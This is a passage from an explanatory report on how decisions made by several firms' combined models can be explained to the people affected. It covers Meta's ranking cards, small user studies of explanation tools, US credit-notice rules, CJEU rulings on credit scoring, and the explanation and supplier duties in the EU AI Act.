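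In June 2023, Meta released 22 cards, 14 for Facebook and eight for Instagram. They list signals that the models use and ways for people to change what they see. Each card includes only the ten most important prediction models, because Meta had found that too much technical detail could make a system harder to understand. Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking* now lists 30 cards.

Unlike most explanation methods, the cards span several components, but each covers only one system. A Facebook feed combines posts from friends, ranked by one system, with posts from strangers, recommended by another, and advertisements. A user who wants to know why a stranger's post appeared above a friend's would have to combine two cards, neither of which contains that user's own data.

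Even a complete card could not explain an individual result. Suppose the bank published a card listing its fraud score, credit score and income checks. The same card would apply to approved and refused applicants, so it could not explain why their results differed. Explaining one person's result would require their own inputs and scores, and the version of the models that ran at the time. Meta changes its models often, so a card may not describe the system that produced last month's feed.

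*How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (Clegg, 2023) describes a separate Meta tool for explaining individual results, called "Why Am I Seeing This?". People can click on a post or advertisement to see how their earlier activity may have influenced the decision to show it. Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also writes that the company withholds some signals it uses to detect harmful content because publishing them could help people evade its defences.

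Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain how their recommender systems generally work, including the main parameters, according to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025). Checks on the controls that go with these explanations can be superficial. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that Meta's auditors confirmed that users could easily find and change their settings, while YouTube's auditors also compared recommendations before and after a change. An easy-to-find control that did nothing could pass the check described for Meta.

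The experiment by Belton and colleagues suggests that general information can still be useful. A card could include much of what helped people in that experiment, such as where the data came from, but it could not show how each applicant compared with earlier ones.

### What happened when people used the tools

Few explanation papers include tests on people, and the tests of system-level tools are small. For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) first interviewed 12 people who worked with agents at their own organisation. Only two were domain experts with limited knowledge of AI. Interviewees complained that logs took days to learn to use and that they couldn't interrupt runs. One sometimes waited ten minutes to see whether a fix had worked.

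The resulting tool, XAGEN, turns an agent system's log into a flowchart, lets users comment on each output, and has a language model judge which tasks failed. Eight colleagues from the same organisation used it to improve two faulty systems, one that designed a web page and one that wrote a review of research. They rated XAGEN higher on understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction than raw logs combined with a commercial monitoring tool.

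Wang and colleagues conclude that the tool helped people locate failures more easily, but they measured only participants' opinions. They plan to measure how long people take to find an error, and whether they find the right one, in future work. Participants liked the language-model judge and sometimes copied its comments into their fixes, but in the studies of failure attribution, language models often named the wrong step. A participant who trusted a wrong verdict might still rate the tool highly.

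XAGEN is for people who build or adjust agent systems. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) comes closer to an end user's situation. It gave 34 people without technical knowledge of AI a chatbot that explained a model's estimate of heart-disease risk. The chatbot combined a language model with several tools, including the risk model, a counterfactual method limited to things patients can change, and a check on whether its advice was practical.

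Participants played the part of a patient and had to find what caused a high risk, how to lower it, and what a particular change would do. Between 82% and 94% completed each task, usually in two or three minutes. The study had no comparison group, so some might have done as well with a simple chart. The tasks also concerned the risk model and not the chatbot's own components, so the study could not show whether participants would notice if the practicality check wrongly rejected good advice.

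The 20 participants who had used chatbots before scored about 19% higher on the tasks than the 14 who hadn't. About 65% of the experienced users looked at the charts to check the chatbot's recommendations, compared with 29% of the novices. Yet the two groups trusted the chatbot about equally. Bhattacharya and colleagues suspect that novices relied on it too much, but they didn't measure this, and they observed no false answers from the chatbot that could have revealed it.

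Neither study measured whether end users could find or contest a fault in a multi-model system. Belton and colleagues asked lay people to challenge wrong decisions, but those decisions came from a single decision tree. A similar experiment could use the man's refusal. Some participants would see only that his debts were too high, while others would also see which firm reported the debts and when they arose. The researchers would then count how many in each group disputed the right record. The experiment should also include correct refusals, because an explanation that led people to dispute every decision would not help them.

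### More detail, but for whom?

A fuller explanation could leave end users worse off. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews a study with more than 1,500 participants, in which people were more likely to accept a recommendation if it came with an explanation, even when the recommendation was wrong. In another study, with 100 participants, longer explanations with more separate ideas slowed people down and left them less satisfied. An explanation that covers three models, two suppliers and a set of rules will be longer than an explanation of one model.

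The usual reply is to give detail in layers. Labarta and colleagues recommend letting users move from a summary to particular cases, change the amount of detail and try alternatives. They note that oversimplified explanations can also reduce trust. The woman might first see that the bank refused her because of her credit score, then open a list of what lowered it, and finally see where each item came from.

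This deals with the length, but it makes response time a problem. Labarta and colleagues cite research showing that a system should respond within about a second to avoid interrupting a user's train of thought. Wrapping the loan system as one function and running LIME on it could take more than an hour. To answer quickly, the bank would have to prepare likely explanations in advance or save the intermediate outputs. Saved outputs would let the bank immediately show which score had crossed a limit and which firm had supplied that score.

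The harder problem is that people have to know what to ask. In the heart-disease study, novices rarely asked follow-up questions and often just thanked the chatbot. Suggested questions, which people in an early trial had requested, didn't solve this, because only four of the 34 participants in the main study used them. Detail on request may therefore mostly help people who are already good at using such systems.

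A system could instead detect when a user needs an explanation and provide one suited to that user, without being asked. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviews 105 studies related to this ideal. Most of the proposals are still concepts, and the field has no standard way to test them.

A bank could choose a better first layer without such a system. It could start with the facts an applicant can check and leave the attributions for those who want them. The man with the previous tenant's debts would have no reason to ask how the records agent searched for his file. But if the refusal listed each debt with its date and the name on the account, he would see the mistake in the first few lines.

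## What is a person owed when several firms' systems made the decision?

An applicant refused by a bank may be legally entitled to facts he can check, depending on where he lives and which firm he asks. Most of the applicable laws require the firm that made a decision to explain that decision, rather than a model. When three firms contributed to a refusal, someone first has to determine whose decision it was.

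### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender that refuses credit must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must also give her specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, the lender can't just say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Those answers could be true of nearly everyone the lender refuses, so they give her nothing to check or change.

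The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, says in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if its link to creditworthiness would be unclear to the applicant, as with the age of her car. This amounts to a limited requirement of faithfulness, because the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, a notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

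The bank could therefore tell the woman with the new address and new phone that it refused her because of "length of residence" and "device". As with the Shapley values, she wouldn't know from these reasons whether applying from her old phone would help.

Lenders also have some freedom in choosing which reasons to list. The CFPB lets them compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed or the average for all applicants, or use any method that gives similar results to either. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for time at her address and 20 for use of credit. If applicants who just passed averaged 25 and 30, she fell 15 points short on time at address and 10 on credit use. If all applicants averaged 20 and 45, she fell 10 short on time at address and 25 on credit use. Two lenders using the same scoring system could therefore lawfully give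 her different main reasons.

Under the interpretation that matters most for multi-model systems, a lender that combines a credit score with human judgement must take its reasons for rejecting an applicant from the component that the applicant failed.

| What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The lender refused her because of the score | The factors in the score |
| She passed the score, but a person then refused her | The factors that person reviewed, even if the score also used them |
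| Her score fell in a grey band, and a person then refused her | Both components |

The CFPB wrote this for one score and one human reviewer, but the same reasoning applies to the bank. The woman failed the fraud rule, so the reasons the bank gives her should come from the fraud check. The credit firm's explanation about her heavy card use would not qualify, because it accurately described the firm's own model but was irrelevant to the refusal. A separate interpretation supports this by requiring lenders to disclose any single factor that triggers an automatic refusal.

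The rule is harder to apply when a system combines its components' outputs before deciding whether an applicant passes. In the arithmetic example, the bank subtracted the fraud score from the credit score, and the applicant did not fail on either score alone. If the bank took its reasons from both scores, as in the grey-band case, it would list her credit cards first, although they had no effect on the result.

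Regulation B changed in 2026, but the duty to give specific reasons remains. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that took effect on 21 July, deals with practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate, lenders that discourage people from applying, and special credit programs. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* sharply criticises the rule for weakening protection against discrimination.

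### Reasons for a score and reasons for a refusal

A second US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on information from elsewhere to disclose that it did so. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. According to a list of notice requirements on RegAlert, the lender must name the credit-reporting agency, give its address and telephone number, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her file. The notice must also state that the agency did not make the decision and can't give the reasons for it.

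The CFPB states explicitly that listing the key factors behind a credit score does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal. In effect, it requires separate model-level (the score) and system-level (the refusal) explanations. Its sample forms put both on the same notice, however. An applicant could read that the bank refused her because of her new address and phone, and a few lines later that heavy card use had lowered her credit score. She might reasonably start by paying off her cards, even though that would not address the bank's stated reasons.

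For the man with the previous tenant's debts, the credit-reporting rules could be more useful than any explanation of a model, because he would learn which firm to contact. The bank would have to give "delinquent credit obligations" as its reason and name the credit firm, and he could then ask that firm for his file. If the debts are in it, the credit firm has mixed up its records; if not, the bank's system probably picked out somebody else's file.

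US law requires the lender to explain the refusal, whichever firm's model caused it. The interpretations contain no exception for a lender whose supplier keeps its factors secret. On a strict reading, a bank that can't find out what raised a fraud score can't use that score to refuse people, which gives it a strong reason to demand the factors in its contract with the supplier. But the wording also allows a looser reading, because the reasons must describe what the *creditor* considered or scored, and the bank considered only the fraud score. A notice that gave only "fraud score" as the reason would tell the woman about as little as being told that she had failed to reach a qualifying score.

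The interpretations do require a notice to show which reasons belong to which firm in one situation, when it gives the reasons of several lenders that refused the same application. They contain no similar rule for a lender's suppliers.

### When a supplier's score is itself the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a firm to make a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. The person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the controller, the firm that decides why and how her data are used.

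A German case tested what happens when one firm calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its clients made the actual decisions.

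In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The CJEU reasoned that otherwise OQ, who had been refused a loan, would get no explanation from either firm. The credit agency, SCHUFA, would owe her none because it had made no decision, and the lender couldn't give her one because lenders generally don't have the information.

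In the loan example, the ruling probably covers the fraud firm. The bank refuses everyone whose fraud score is over the limit, so the score determines the outcome even more firmly than SCHUFA's did. If so, the woman could ask the fraud firm directly how it reached her score. It is less clear whether the ruling covers the credit firm, because a good income might make up for a low credit score, and the CJEU did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply.

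More suppliers would make the test harder to meet. If a bank averaged scores from ten firms, so that no single low score led to a refusal, it would be difficult to argue that any one of the ten had made the decision. Only the bank would then have to explain the decision, without knowing what went into the scores, which would reopen the gap that the CJEU had tried to close.

### What the explanation has to contain

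In the second case, a phone company refused an Austrian customer, CK, a €10-a-month mobile contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. The refusal was apparently based on a different calculation from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to her.

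An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK needed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check all this, Dun & Bradstreet would also have had to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) set a different standard. The firm must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow it. The firm can't refuse to explain because its system is complex. The CJEU suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, much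 like those Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

The word "actually" means that the legal standard requires a faithful explanation. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment of CK differed from the one it had shown her, the company would have to explain the difference. A general description such as Meta's system cards would probably not meet the standard, because the person must be able to understand which of her own data the firm used.

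A firm can't refuse simply by calling its method a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that denied access as a general rule whenever it would reveal a business secret.

The same procedure applies when an explanation contains someone else's personal data. The bank can't use the previous tenant's credit file as a reason to keep the whole trace from the refused man. If the two sides disagree, the authority or the court can read the trace and decide which parts he should get.

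He may not need this right. The CJEU pointed out that people can check whether their data are correct under the general right of access, which applies whether or not a decision was automated. A copy of the credit firm's data about him could reveal the errors in his recorded debts without an explanation of how the score works.

These rights can take a long time to enforce. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to explain its assessment properly, and that decision became final. CK was still trying to have it enforced when the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

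### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right that also covers decisions in which a human takes part. Under Article 86, a person can obtain clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide them. The right covers decisions that are based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III to the Act and that significantly affect a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess creditworthiness are on the list.

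Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it matters most when a loan officer makes the final decision and the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions may not apply. Of the rules discussed here, it comes closest to requiring a system-level explanation, because the deployer has to explain both the AI system's role and the decision.

It might still not help the woman the bank refused because of her fraud score. Annex III leaves out systems used to detect financial fraud, so the model that led the bank to refuse her is probably not a high-risk system. The bank's own model for estimating default probably is one, but it did not cause the refusal.

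Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but until the provisions that classify systems as high-risk also apply, a bank can argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those provisions, along with the other main rules for high-risk systems in Annex III, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not amend or postpone Article 86.

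An exemption for older systems supports the bank's argument. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the postponed rules begin to apply, the Act covers the firms that supply and use it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Every credit model in use today is old enough to qualify. Read literally, the exemption means that a private bank owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027, and owes none after that as long as it keeps the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

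The exemption depends on when a supplier first sold a particular version, not on when each customer bought it. A credit model first sold in November 2027 could therefore go to new banks for years without losing the exemption. It is unclear whether refitting a model to new data counts as a significant change in its design. Courts could also decide that the exemption was meant to spare firms the technical requirements, not to take a right away from individuals.

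Enforcement may be uneven too. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that several member states had yet to appoint authorities to supervise certain AI systems.

### What suppliers owe the firm that has to explain

In Article 25, the AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the firm that develops it or has it developed, to make a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This rule applies to credit systems from December 2027, and the European Parliament and Council added fines for breaking it.

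If the bank built its own default model, it is both provider and deployer, and could use Article 25 to ask the credit firm for the information behind a score. If it bought the model from another company, it is normally only the deployer, and the Article 25 agreement is between that company and the credit firm. The bank would then have to rely on the instructions that providers must give their customers, which should include information to help interpret the system's output. The applicant is not a party to any of these agreements.

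Article 25 also exempts some suppliers. It does not require an agreement with people who publish free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If a firm turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general office assistant to assess loan applications, the original supplier must normally help with documentation and testing. It does not have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

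### Three explanations and nobody to combine them

For the woman refused because of her fraud score, the duties divide roughly as follows.

| Firm | United States | European Union, under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Specific reasons, taken from the fraud check | How it used her data to reach the refusal |
| Fraud firm | No reasons for the refusal | How it reached her score, because the score settled the matter |
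| Credit firm | A copy of her file, but no reasons for the refusal | The data it holds about her, and how it reached her score if lenders rely strongly on it |

Under the US approach, a person has one firm to ask for an explanation, but that firm may not know the answer. In the EU, a person can ask the firm that does know, provided they find out that it exists and its score had enough influence on the decision. They then have to combine the different firms' explanations themselves.

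In her case, that is easy. The bank can tell her that it would have approved her if her fraud score had been below the limit, and the fraud firm can tell her that applying from a known device would have lowered it. From these two explanations, she can work out that she should apply again from her old phone.

It would not work for the applicant in the arithmetic example, whose credit cards raise both scores equally. The bank could tell her that she would have been approved if her fraud score had been 1 point lower. This may well meet the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because a score about her is personal data too, and the bank has shown how a different score would have changed the result. The fraud firm could add that having two fewer cards would have lowered its score by 1 point. Both statements are true, and if lenders rely strongly on the fraud score, both firms may have done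 everything the GDPR requires.

But giving up two cards would not get her approved, because her credit score would fall as well. The firms could find this out by exchanging attributions, as Chen and colleagues propose, but neither Regulation B nor the two CJEU rulings require them to.
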